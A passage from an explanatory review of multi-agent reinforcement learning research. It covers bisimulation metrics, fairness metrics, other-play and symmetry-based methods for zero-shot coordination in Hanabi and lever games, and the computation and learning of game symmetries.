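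Zhang and colleagues also object that the formula fixes the weights of the reward gap and the later differences in advance, so they let training adjust the balance. With MICo, the weight on later differences rose in all nine tasks, while with SimSR it rose in some and fell in others, so no single setting would have suited them all. The table gives scores for four of the nine tasks. They added each metric to a learning method called DrQ-v2.

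| Task | DrQ-v2 alone | MICo | MICo, revised | SimSR | SimSR, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Hard | 572 | 307 | 963 | 95 | 857 |
| Cheetah Run | 691 | 483 | 791 | 767 | 848 |
| Quadruped Walk | 680 | 249 | 652 | 575 | 786 |
| Hopper Hop | 189 | 227 | 274 | 79 | 230 |

The agent did worse with each of the old metrics than with no metric in seven of the nine tasks. The revised MICo beat DrQ-v2 in eight tasks, and the revised SimSR beat it in all nine. The results for the metric methods are averages of only three runs. The tasks had their ordinary backgrounds, so the gains show better learning rather than a better ability to ignore distractions.

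*PAMD* (Roh, Bae and Choi, 2026) keeps the same target but changes how the system measures distance between codes. Most methods use a fixed formula, which gives every direction in the space of codes the same importance everywhere. *PAMD* uses a small network to set the weights for each pair, but the distance must still be computed from the difference between the two codes. This raised the score of a version of DBC from 350 to 524 on Cheetah Run and from 630 to 860 on a finger-spinning task. On Cheetah Run it also kept a clear lead when natural videos replaced the background. Still, 524 is well below the 691 that Zhang and colleagues list for DrQ-v2 without any metric, though the set-ups differ.

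When Roh and colleagues let a network compute the distance without constraints, the agent's scores dropped. The network matched the targets even with the encoder frozen, so the training error fell without any change in the encoder's codes. A low error on the metric is therefore poor evidence that a system has learned what to ignore.

Rare rewards cause a different failure. No distance can exceed the largest reward gap divided by 1 − γ, so if the agent has not yet received any reward, every distance shrinks towards zero and all states look the same. By this metric, a robot that has never hit a crate cannot tell a blocked corridor from a clear one. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this known bound and replaces the observed rewards with predictions that contain some randomness, which keeps the distances above zero. This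 helps the agents explore, but random differences between predictions also separate states that ought to match.

### "Close enough" does not carry over

Even with a perfect metric, the builder has to choose a threshold below which two observations match. Let A, B and C be three positions of an oncoming robot. A and B are 0.3 apart, B and C are 0.3 apart, and A and C are 0.6 apart. With a threshold of 0.4, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. If the system acts alike on every matching pair, it also has to act alike on A and C. A longer chain of steps, each below the threshold, could connect a clear corridor to a blocked one, and the system would then have to act alike in both.

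Sorting the positions into groups breaks the chain, but someone has to decide where. One builder starts with A and puts everything within 0.4 of it into the first group, which then contains B. The other starts with C, and B ends up with C. The two systems share a metric and a threshold, and they still disagree about B. For separate builders to act alike, they have to agree on the groups themselves. (Sensor noise adds further disagreements near the edges.)

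Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) avoid the threshold in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They wanted to prevent discrimination in decisions about people, such as which credit card to offer. The decision-maker gives each case a probability for each outcome, and the probabilities for two cases may differ by no more than the distance between them (a Lipschitz condition). For a yes-or-no decision, probabilities of "yes" of 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.8 for C satisfy this condition, so the probability changes gradually along the chain.

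Gradual change suits a lender better than a pair of robots. Two robots that meet at B and each pick a side at random can still crash, although always swerving right would also satisfy the condition. When the action has to change, as it does for the crate, the condition allows a switch from always swerving to always stopping only if the two cases are at least 1 apart. The builder then has to scale the metric so that such cases are at least that far apart.

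### Two builders, two metrics

A bisimulation metric depends on the task and its rewards, and in Castro's version also on a policy. If one builder's reward penalises scratched paint and another's does not, two paths along a rough wall, only one of which scrapes it, will differ under the first reward but may be at distance zero under the second.

Tao and colleagues measure such differences by extending the metric to pairs of tasks, so that it can compare a state in one task with the same state in the other. Their bound shows how quickly small differences add up. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and reward gaps are at most 1. If the rewards are identical in both tasks, the largest possible distance is 10, and transition probabilities that differ by at most one percentage point can put a state up to 0.9 from its counterpart. If the transitions are identical but the rewards differ by 0.05 at every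 step, the distance can be up to 0.5. Either distance would exceed a threshold of 0.4.

Distances between tasks also provably obey the triangle inequality, so going through a third task is never shorter than going directly. A published reference task could therefore help two builders compare their tasks without showing each other their models. If each builder measures the distance from their own task to the reference, the two tasks can be no further apart than the sum of those distances.

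Because the distance depends on the policy, it can make an arbitrary habit look like a fact about the task. Luo and colleagues point out that even an optimal policy may break ties according to the background. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.9 now and another gives a reward of 1 at the next step, so that with a discount of 0.9 they are equally good. If the robot takes the early reward in front of a blue wall and the late one in front of a white wall, the two views are 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 apart under Castro's version, although only the wall differs. An encoder trained on that distance will represent the two colours differently, which makes it easy for the robot to keep its habit.

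In self-play, the distance between two observations can depend on the partner's habits, because the metric treats everything outside the agent, including the partner, as part of the transitions and rewards. Take the crossing with the traffic light, where the cars earn 1 if exactly one of them goes. If the partner tosses a coin, going and waiting are each worth ½ whether the agent's light is red or green, so the distance between red and green is 0. If the partner instead goes when its own light is green and waits when it is red, going is worth 1 when the agent's light is green and 0 when it is red. The distance is then 1, even though the road and the reward are the same.

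A third partner, trained elsewhere, goes on red and waits on green. For a car trained with that partner, the distance between the colours is also 1, so two cars can have identical metrics and opposite conventions. Comparing metrics between builders can show that one system ignores a difference the other uses, but it can't show that two systems use a difference in the same way.

One could exclude the partner's habits by comparing the colours for each joint action, meaning each combination of the two cars' actions. Each joint action gets the same reward at red as at green, so the distance is 0 whatever the partner does. This protects against private codes but also discards useful signals such as the light. For a builder who doesn't know the partner, this method seems the better default, with exceptions for signals the builders have agreed on.

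### Metrics from human judgement

When the purpose is fairness, the difference between two applicants shouldn't be measured by its effect on an agent's reward, because a lender may profit from distinguishing applicants whom society thinks it should treat alike. Dwork and colleagues therefore want the metric to come from outside the lender. They imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it, with the metric made public and open to revision. The lender can then pursue its own aims within the limits the metric sets.

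The scheme deliberately leaves many choices open. Giving everyone the same probabilities always satisfies it. Two advertisers can also comply with the same metric even if one aims at people with poor credit and the other at people with good credit. A shared metric alone would therefore not make two systems choose alike.

Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying access to a metric is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. According to *(De)Noise* (2024), some later researchers assumed the metric was given, while others derived it from known correct answers, from distances between transformed features, or from people's judgements of which cases are similar. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) cites Ilvento's proposal to use a human arbiter.

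Asking people about every pair is impractical, since 1,000 applicants make 499,500 pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes that a panel of experts instead score how different the applicants are in a small sample of pairs. It also notes that no method based on such a sample can guarantee fair treatment for every pair, because the experts might have insisted on similar treatment for a pair they were never asked about.

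Judges also disagree, and asking them more questions won't always resolve it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of how researchers handle disagreement between people who label text, notes that such disagreement can be systematic and reflect real differences in perspective tied to demographics or lived experience. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) studies how annotators' demographics affect their fairness judgements, and how this affects classifiers trained on them. Averaging such judgements can produce a metric that doesn't match any of the judges' views.

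Another response is to satisfy every judge at once. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) calculates how far this can move people's scores. In its example, five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and two communities hold that similar people's scores may differ by at most 0.05. The first community considers the first and second person similar, and also the third and fourth. Moving each of those four scores by 0.1 is enough to satisfy it. The second community considers the second and third person similar, and also the fourth and fifth, which would also take moves of 0.1. Satisfying both communities requires every neighbouring pair to be within 0.05, so the first and last scores can be at most 0.2 apart and have to move by 0.4 each.

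The chain that caused trouble for a single threshold thus reappears when judges disagree, even if no judge's own standard contains one. Shah proves that with n people, satisfying every candidate standard can require changing the scores by up to n − 1 times as much as satisfying only the one that requires the most change. The example reaches that limit. If only one of the standards will apply, it is worth finding out which before changing the scores.

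Shah's results also suggest which questions to ask. In a family of cases like this one, a fixed number of questions about who is similar to whom identifies the right standard, however many people there are, if we know how reliable the answers are. When the tolerance is small, those answers are enough for a correction at most twice as large as necessary. Getting close to the smallest possible correction requires asking how large a gap in scores is acceptable, and the number of those questions grows with the square of the number of people.

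## Removing differences known to be arbitrary

A builder can identify some arbitrary differences without a metric. For example, they can list the 120 permutations of Hanabi's colours or the mirror images of a symmetrical room without asking a panel of judges or training an encoder. After listing these symmetries, they still have to stop agents from attaching private meanings to the labels.

### Other-play

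The best-known method is other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced with the lever game. It is self-play with scrambled labels, and each training episode has three steps:

1. Draw a relabelling from the list at random for each agent separately. In Hanabi, one player's red might become blue while the partner's red becomes green.
2. Play the episode, translating each agent's observations into its own labels and its actions back again. The relabellings stay fixed until the episode ends.
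3. Adjust the policies to raise the score, then draw new relabellings for the next episode.

Over many episodes, the agents learn whatever gives the best average score across the relabellings. Let J(π¹, π²) be the expected total reward when the first player follows policy π¹ and the second follows π². Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²). Other-play maximises

J_OP(π) = the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ in Φ

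where Φ is the list of symmetries and φ(π²) is the second player's policy after the relabelling φ. The formula relabels one player and the training relabels both, but the result is the same. Giving both players the same relabelling never changes the score, so only the mismatch between their labels matters.

Suppose a pair of agents in the lever game has learned always to pull lever 3, one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1. Other-play randomly relabels those nine levers, so the partner's "lever 3" is equally likely to be any of them, and the pair's expected reward is 1/9. The relabelling never affects the lever that gives 0.9, so a pair that always pulls it still gets 0.9. In 30 runs, agents trained with other-play learned to pull that lever and also scored 0.9 with partners from other runs.

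Agents can still use a colour hint to tell a partner about cards of that colour, because the hint and the cards change names together. A private code, such as hinting the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", fails because the partner usually sees that colour under another name.

Other-play is also useful in simulations where a private code would be unrealistic. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026), simulated people earn a reward for conforming to their neighbours. Under ordinary training, they could all settle on the same first guess before hearing from anyone. Other-play is meant to prevent this.

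### Hanabi with machines and with people

Hu and colleagues started from SAD, the strongest learning method for Hanabi at the time. They also tried a version with an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. Each row of the table gives average scores for twelve agents.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
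| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely lowered self-play scores and greatly improved cross-play scores. But the prediction exercise, which has nothing to do with symmetry, helped slightly more on its own. Some other-play agents also still used private codes. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours leaves that code unchanged, so other-play did not discourage it.

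Other-play also depends heavily on the training method underneath. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich and colleagues combined it with another standard method, IPPO, and used all 120 colour permutations. Cross-play rose from 4.02 to only 8.61. (Symmetries that the agents had learned for themselves brought it to 21.64.)

Hu and colleagues then tested two bots with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best other-play bot and one with a published self-play bot, without knowing anything about either. Two different people played each deck, one with each bot, to even out the luck of the deal. Teams that lost all three lives kept their points.

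| | Other-play bot | Self-play bot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games in which the team lost all its lives | 45% | 85% |

The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. The self-play bot was a fairly strong baseline, averaging 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but this cross-play between near-copies was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

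This was an early result, and later work relied more on human data. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two bots built using human game data did better with unfamiliar people than human experts did, although experts still did clearly better than the bots when playing with other experts. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) replaced the volunteers with agents trained on about 147,600 human games, and found that existing methods still had considerable difficulty playing with these agents.

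### Building the symmetry in

Other-play shows an agent many relabelled examples and leaves it to learn the pattern, which it may do imperfectly. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, enforce the pattern by averaging. For every relabelling g in a set G, they relabel the input x, run the network f on it and translate the output back. The new network's output is the average of the results:

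S(f)(x) = (1/|G|) × the sum of g⁻¹(f(g(x))) over all g in G

Suppose a Hanabi agent hints "red" 90% of the time when its partner holds a useful red card, but hints "blue" 50% of the time in the same situation with a blue card. Averaging these probabilities over the swap of red and blue gives 70% in both cases.

The new network is always equivariant. If someone permutes the colours in the input, the calculation goes through the same relabelled inputs in a different order, and the output changes correspondingly. This requires G to be a group. In particular, applying one relabelling after another must give a relabelling that is also in G, so a random handful of permutations won't work.

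A builder can put the averaging inside the network before training, so that training can only produce equivariant policies. Each decision then takes one pass through the network for every relabelling, which means 120 passes for five interchangeable colours and more than 3.6 million for ten. Muglich and colleagues therefore used small groups, either the five rotations of the colours around a ring or ten permutations that also include the reversals. They trained ordinary networks on random relabellings from the group and added the averaging after training. With the group of ten, these agents scored an average of 16.08 in cross-play and lost all their lives in 19.7% of games. The other-play agents of 2020, trained on all 120 permutations, averaged 15.32 and lost all their lives in 30.8%.

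The averaging also works on finished agents, however they were trained. The table shows cross-play scores before and after.

| Agents | As trained | Averaged over 5 | Averaged over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.57 | 13.62 |
| Other-play | 15.32 | 16.07 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.77 | 23.89 |

Averaging does not change an equivariant policy, so the gain for the other-play agents confirms that scrambled labels had not made them fully equivariant. The gains are modest, though, and agents that started with strong private codes still played badly. Comparisons between separately trained groups, such as 16.08 against 15.32, also deserve some caution, since Muglich and colleagues warn that average cross-play scores can vary greatly with the batch size, the seeds and even the number of processors used for simulation.

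Averaging a finished policy can also reduce it to nearly random play if it behaves very differently under each relabelling. In the lever game, averaging turns "always pull lever 3" into "pick one of the nine at random", which is perfectly equivariant but earns only 1/9 on average. Training with the symmetry built in would have found the lever that pays 0.9. Retraining is therefore the better choice when it is feasible, and averaging is best kept as a quick repair for agents that are already fairly consistent.

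### Gaps in the list

All these methods remove only the differences on the list. In one *OvercookedV2* kitchen, only one cook sees the recipe, and the obvious symmetry is swapping the two ingredients. The study that introduced the kitchen reported a cross-play score of 47 for other-play with that swap. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used the same swap and got 116.8 after changing the input format from a map of the whole kitchen, with the unseen parts blank, to a small view centred on the agent. With the original format, their agents also formed conventions about fixed positions in the kitchen, which swapping ingredients does not prevent.

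A complete list of arbitrary differences can leave agents with no basis for choosing. Benintendi and colleagues also asked two agents to try to choose the same card from five, with interchangeable colours and positions. Agents trained with other-play did no better than chance, even when paired with agents they had trained with. That is the correct result if no card stands out and neither agent can see what the other is considering. The failure is at least visible during training, so the builder knows that the agents need some other signal.

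### Two habits that survive every relabelling

A worse failure does not show up in training. To study it, Treutlein and colleagues first defined the label-free coordination problem, which makes precise the idea of having no shared labels. Several builders receive the same task, but its states, actions, observations and players are renamed at random for each builder. Each builder trains a full team with the same learning algorithm and keeps one member. The kept members then play the original task together, and the problem is to find the learning algorithm that gives the highest expected score.

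Hu and colleagues argued that other-play was the best possible choice for builders in this position. Their proof assumed that only one policy maximises the other-play score, but this can be false. In one small counterexample, two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They earn 1 in each round if they match and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

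Without shared labels, the players can only choose levers at random in the first round, so their average score for that round is 0. If they fail to match, they have to choose randomly again, because they would fail again if both repeated or both switched. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating the lever that worked or both switching to the other one. Either strategy scores 1 in the second round after a match, so its average score over the whole game is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

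Scrambling the labels cannot separate these habits. A relabelling lasts for the whole episode, so "the same lever as before" refers to the same lever whatever its name, and so does "the other lever". No relabelling turns one habit into the other either. Yet when a player who repeats meets one who switches, they always fail in the second round after succeeding in the first, and their expected score is −½. If half of all training runs produce each habit, the average cross-play score is 0. (With three levers the tie disappears, since "switch" no longer picks out a single lever after a match.)

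Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties of this kind, rather than insufficient training, may explain why Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agents scored over 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play. Nobody has shown this directly, but the agent that read every colour hint as "play your fifth card" had the kind of habit that such ties could produce.

### A shared tie-breaking rule

As a remedy, Treutlein and colleagues propose that the builders agree on a function that ranks the policies other-play can produce. Each builder trains several policies and keeps the highest-ranked one. The function must not depend on labels, and it must always rank a single policy highest. They prove that other-play with such a function is optimal for the label-free problem, and that no builder gains by being the only one to switch to a different algorithm.

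To rank a policy, they play 2,048 episodes with random relabellings. They then replace the labels in each history with numbers in order of first appearance. Pulling the same lever twice becomes "0, 0" and switching levers becomes "0, 1", whatever the levers were called. A neural network with random weights, generated from a seed that all the builders share, turns each rewritten history into a number. The policy's rank is the average of these numbers over all the episodes and both orders of the players.

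They trained 320 policies with other-play and divided them into ten sets of 32, each representing one builder. One habit appeared in 51% of the policies and the other in 49%. The table shows the average cross-play score between builders by the number of policies each could choose from. The maximum score in the second game, described below, is 2.

| Policies per builder | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
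|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round lever game | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Asymmetric lever game | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 1.97 |

In the two-round game, eight policies were enough to reach the maximum of ½. A builder needs several because the rule can pick the favoured habit only if at least one policy has it. With two policies, both have the wrong habit about a quarter of the time, but with eight, all of them have it only about once in 256 times.

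The method works, but Treutlein and colleagues consider it unsatisfactory. Zero-shot coordination was meant to spare builders from making arbitrary agreements in advance, and sharing a random network is such an agreement. Only four of the 20 random networks they tried favoured "repeat", which they regard as the more reasonable habit. The other sixteen would have made every builder's agent abandon a lever that had just worked.

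They acknowledge that a central authority could recommend one function for many tasks, or that builders might share a natural preference, such as one for simple policies. The first option seems reasonable for firms that already follow a common standard, because one published function would cover tasks whose labels nobody has agreed on. But it doesn't help with a partner whose builder has never heard of the function.

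### When none of the tied policies is sensible

The asymmetric lever game supports the stronger objection that sometimes no tie-breaking rule could pick a good policy. It has three rounds and three levers. In the first two rounds, the players earn 1 if both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and otherwise lose 1. In the third round, they earn 1 if the first player pulls lever 3, whatever the second player does.

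That last task is trivial, but it gives the players different roles. After a mismatch in the first round, they no longer need to toss coins, because one can stay while the other switches. Other-play therefore reaches an expected score of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. But either player could be the one who switches after a mismatch, and after a match they can still both repeat or both switch. This allows four incompatible policies, all of which appeared in training. The most common accounted for 44% of runs, so builders could agree to keep whichever policy appears most often. That rule would be of little use in the two-round game, where the split was 51 to 49.

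Nothing in the third-round task determines who should give way in the second round. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer a policy that tosses coins after a mismatch, as in the two-round game. If both players do this and repeat after a match, they earn 0 + ½ + 1 = 1.5 on average. Because this is less than 2, other-play never learns that policy, so no tie-breaking rule can choose it. An average of 1.5 is still much better than the 0.90 that other-play earned between builders without a tie-breaking rule.

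Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the label-free problem needs replacing. They propose a version in which builders may share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the distinction between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and leave it to others to define.

### How much relabelling is too much?

The requirement that a solution ignore labels is older than this field. In their 1988 theory of how to choose among a game's equilibria, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten required the choice to stay the same when someone renames the players or their actions. Their version allows more relabelling than other-play does, and Treutlein and colleagues demonstrate the drawback using a two-round game with ten levers instead of two.

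Under other-play, players who match in the first round repeat their lever, since switching would mean choosing among nine others. Players who don't match choose at random between the two levers already pulled. Harsanyi and Selten's framework splits each player into separate agents, one for every possible history, and a relabelling can rename the levers differently for the second round. "The lever we both just pulled" then has no fixed meaning, so the players must choose at random in both rounds. Their expected score is −1.6, compared with −0.7 under other-play. For the same reason, players in this framework could never learn what each other's messages mean.

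Both approaches ignore labels, but they differ on whether a lever counts as the same lever in the next round. Under Harsanyi and Selten's relabellings, players cannot use a success in one round to guide their choices in the next. Other-play's relabellings allow this, but players may do so in incompatible ways. Treutlein and colleagues ask whether an intermediate notion of symmetry would avoid both problems, but leave the question open.

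## Finding arbitrary differences that nobody has listed

Other-play and similar methods remove only the differences on the builder's list, and the builder may not know what to put on it. Hanabi's colours are easy to spot because they are printed on the cards. A program would have to find the symmetries in a building with hundreds of rooms, or in a task a robot sees only through a camera. It could calculate them from a full description of the task or learn them from the behaviour of trained agents.

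### Calculating the symmetries

In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study games in which every player moves once and a table lists the payoffs for each combination of actions. Suppose two robots each choose a room in a building. They earn 2 if they choose the same room, 1 if their rooms share a door, and 0 otherwise. If there are three rooms in a row, swapping the names of the two end rooms leaves every payoff the same, but swapping the names of an end room and the middle room changes some payoffs. Apart from swapping the robots, the symmetries of this game are the symmetries of the floor plan.

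Mathematically, the floor plan is a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. The same method turns any graph into a game, so a program that finds the symmetries of any game can also find those of any graph. A program that finds the symmetries of any graph can also find those of any game. Tewolde and colleagues turn a game into a graph with a point for every player, action and outcome, and the symmetries of that graph match those of the game. They conclude that finding all the symmetries of a game is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs differ only in the names of their points. This holds even for games with two players who share a reward. Such a game is a Dec-POMDP that lasts one step, so the problem is at least as hard for Dec-POMDPs in general.

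According to *Geometric Complexity Theory and Graph Isomorphism* (2026), graph isomorphism is one of a handful of problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm but are not known to be NP-complete. The number of steps in a polynomial-time algorithm grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check. In November 2026, Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz proved in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* that n^O(log n) steps are enough for a graph with n points. That number grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2^n.

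Their algorithm also returns a graph's symmetries compactly, as a set of relabellings that generate all the others. In Hanabi, two relabellings generate all 120: swapping red and blue, and moving every colour one place around a ring.

In practice, computers generally have little trouble with graph isomorphism, as Science News reported in *New algorithm cracks graph problem*. The difficult graphs are those in which large sets of points still look alike after every quick check. For the tasks in this field, size is the bigger obstacle. A Hanabi deck has about 10^56 distinguishable orders, so nobody can write out the graph.

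Tewolde and colleagues also identify some easy cases. A program can quickly find actions that are exact duplicates for one player, or players who can swap places while every action keeps its name. If the number of actions per player is capped, it can also find all the symmetries in polynomial time, so the hard cases are those where several players have many actions each. The running time is polynomial in the size of the payoff table, though, and the table grows exponentially with the number of players. If the game is written in a more compact form that lists only which players affect one another, the problem can be hard even with two actions per player.

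An exact search also misses symmetries that are only slightly broken. Suppose two players earn 12 if they both choose yellow, both choose blue or both choose green, but 10 if they both choose red. The first three colours are interchangeable, so the players should choose red, just as they would choose the odd lever. If the payoffs for yellow, blue and green change to 11.9, 12 and 12.1, the exact symmetries among the colours disappear. Tewolde and colleagues cite Eric van Damme's 1997 argument that the slightest uncertainty about the payoffs may still be reason enough for both players to choose red, but they leave a general treatment of approximate symmetries to future work.

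### Finding a strategy that respects them

Knowing the symmetries does not make it easy to find a good strategy. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all its symmetries, meaning that the relabellings leave the players' strategies unchanged. When players share a reward, it is trivial to find an equilibrium that ignores this requirement, because a program can simply pick the highest entry in the payoff table. Tewolde and colleagues prove that adding the requirement makes the problem as hard as finding a point where gradient descent stops. (Gradient descent is the method of repeated small improvements used to train most neural networks.)

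This suggests that builders generally can't expect to do much better than ordinary step-by-step training, which may end at a poor equilibrium. In the lever game, for example, small improvements lead players who rarely pull the odd lever to stop pulling it, so they earn 1/9 instead of 0.9.

The problem becomes easier when there are many symmetries. An orbit is a set of actions that the symmetries can turn into one another. A strategy that respects the symmetries gives every action in an orbit the same probability. The lever game has ten levers but only two orbits, so one number describes the whole strategy. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a program can find a suitable equilibrium in polynomial time if the number of orbits is bounded.

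In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, a program can find an equilibrium that respects every symmetry without knowing any of them. It chooses the equilibrium with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which spreads the players' choices as evenly as possible. This works because averaging equilibria in these games gives another equilibrium with the same payoffs. Averaging can lower the payoffs in a coordination game. For example, averaging "both pull lever 1" and "both pull lever 2" has each player pick one of the two levers at random, so they fail to match half the time.

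### Learning from costs and frequencies

A program can avoid the calculation by comparing trained agents. If a symmetry turns one optimal policy into another, and nothing in training favours either, separate training runs should produce both equally often. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) use this idea in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* to recover the symmetries from the policies. Their method needs only the symmetries that make good policies incompatible with each other. They say that finding all the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP is NP-hard, but the link to graph isomorphism doesn't support a claim that strong.

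In one example, a robot moves to a place on a grid to signal which of five goals it has been given, and a camera infers the goal from where the robot stops. Longer movements use more energy. The most common goal comes up 44% of the time, and the others come up about 22%, 15%, 11% and 9% of the time.

The number of steps each message takes and the frequency of each goal together determine one code, in which the message with the fewest steps stands for the most common goal, the one with the next fewest for the next most common, and so on. If the five messages take 1 to 5 steps, this code averages about 2.2 steps per message, while the reverse order averages 3.8. Two builders who have never spoken can therefore arrive at the same code, provided no two useful messages take the same number of steps.

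In a harder version, the robot has 17 messages. One is cheapest, and the other 16 form four groups of four with equal costs. Self-play agents pick one message from each group arbitrarily. Quasi-equivalence discovery (QED) deals with this in a loop:

1. Train a set of good policies, using other-play with whatever relabellings the program has found so far. At the start there are none.
2. For each pair of policies, search for a relabelling that makes one behave like the other.
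3. Keep the relabellings that give a close match.
4. Repeat until agents do about as well with partners from other runs as with their own.

The table shows how well agents from separate runs communicated, measured as the average probability of guessing the correct goal.

| Training | 10 messages, all with different costs | 17 messages, many with equal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.42 | 0.24 |
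| Self-play, best runs only | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-play, symmetries given | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| QED | 0.96 | 0.93 |

QED did as well as other-play did with the correct list, but only when it had both clues. With equally common goals, it scored 0.20, which is chance for five goals. With free messages and unequally common goals, it scored 0.27, less than the 0.44 from always guessing the most common goal. When every message is interchangeable, none of them can carry a meaning.

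The builders' agents must also face the same frequencies and need the same effort for each movement. Different movements might be easy for two robots with different arms, and then each robot would find a different best code. Bullard and colleagues add that suboptimal policies can lead QED to learn wrong relabellings, so they kept only the best 10% of training runs.

### Expected return symmetries

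In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich and colleagues applied a similar idea to longer games and widened the definition of a symmetry. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling of actions and observations that turns every optimal policy into an optimal policy.

"Optimal" has a special meaning here. An ordinary optimal policy never reaches most situations, so a relabelling could scramble its behaviour there without lowering its score. The definition therefore considers only policies that try every action some of the time, and better actions more often:

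probability of action a after history h = exp(Q(h, a)/α) / the sum of exp(Q(h, b)/α) over all available actions b

Here Q(h, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a after history h and then follows the policy, with partners who also follow it. The temperature α controls how often the agent tries worse actions. The optimal policies are the ones of this form with the highest self-play score.

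Suppose three actions are worth 10, 4 and 0, and α is 2. The policy takes them about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6% of the time. If it took the two worse actions equally often, swapping them would leave the policy unchanged, and the swap would count as a symmetry even though one is better than the other.

Every exact symmetry meets this definition. Muglich and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the end of the task, where no reward remains. If the relabelled actions have the same values as the originals at one step, they also have the same values at the step before, because an exact symmetry preserves the rewards, transitions and observations. Equal values give equal probabilities and an equal total score, so the relabelled policy is still optimal.

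Some relabellings meet the definition without being exact symmetries. One example is the game in which matching on the first option gives a reward of 1 immediately and matching on the second gives a reward of 1 a step later. The value of each option is the probability that the partner chooses it. At a temperature of 0.25, there are two optimal policies, one that chooses the first option about 97.9% of the time and one that chooses it about 2.1% of the time. Swapping the options turns each policy into the other, even though the rewards arrive at different times.

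The learning method found this swap, but the test was easy. The only candidates were the swap and leaving everything unchanged. Both preserve the score, and Muglich and colleagues added a small bias against leaving everything unchanged.

Knowing about the swap doesn't help the players in that game, because they still can't tell which option a stranger will choose. It would help if there were also a third option that paid 0.9 when both players chose it. Other-play with only the exact symmetries would then be the same as self-play, and separate teams could settle on either of the options that pay 1. If other-play also used the swap, each of those two options would be worth only ½ on average, so it would choose the third.

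### How the search works in Hanabi

For a game as large as Hanabi, nobody can check every optimal policy. Muglich and colleagues instead search for relabellings that preserve the score of a small pool of policies. Each simulated builder does the following:

1. Train six self-play policies from different random seeds and stop changing them.
2. Pick two of the game's 20 actions at random, such as "hint red" and "hint blue", and swap them for both players.
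3. Train a network to alter the observations so that the six policies score as highly as possible despite the swap. For this pair of hints, the network could restore the full score by exchanging red and blue in everything the players see.
4. Do this for 64 swaps and keep the 11 relabellings with the highest scores.
5. Search again with another 64 random swaps. This time, also train each relabelling to preserve the score when combined with those from the first round, and to restore the original observation when applied twice. Keep the best 11.
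6. Use these 11 for other-play, train five policies and enter the best one in cross-play.

Most of the 11 relabellings must involve something other than the known symmetries, which exchange two colours. Of the 190 ways to swap two actions, only ten exchange two colour hints, so a random sample of 64 contains three or four of those on average.

The relabellings are only approximate symmetries. Exact symmetries would preserve the score however many were combined. Ordinary self-play policies score 24.04, but when Muglich and colleagues tried the final relabellings on six policies from outside the pool, the average score was 23.32 after one relabelling, 22.16 after two in a row and 20.94 after three.

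The search also takes a lot of compute. Each network in the second round trained for 2.25 billion simulated steps, or 144 billion steps for 64 swaps.

### Results in Hanabi

The table compares three groups of five agents, all trained with the same underlying method, IPPO.

| Training | Self-play | Average cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO alone | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-play with all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
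| Other-play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

This is a large improvement with almost no loss in self-play, and the program needed no list of symmetries. Each of the five agents used its own pool and its own 11 relabellings, so they could work together without finding the same set.

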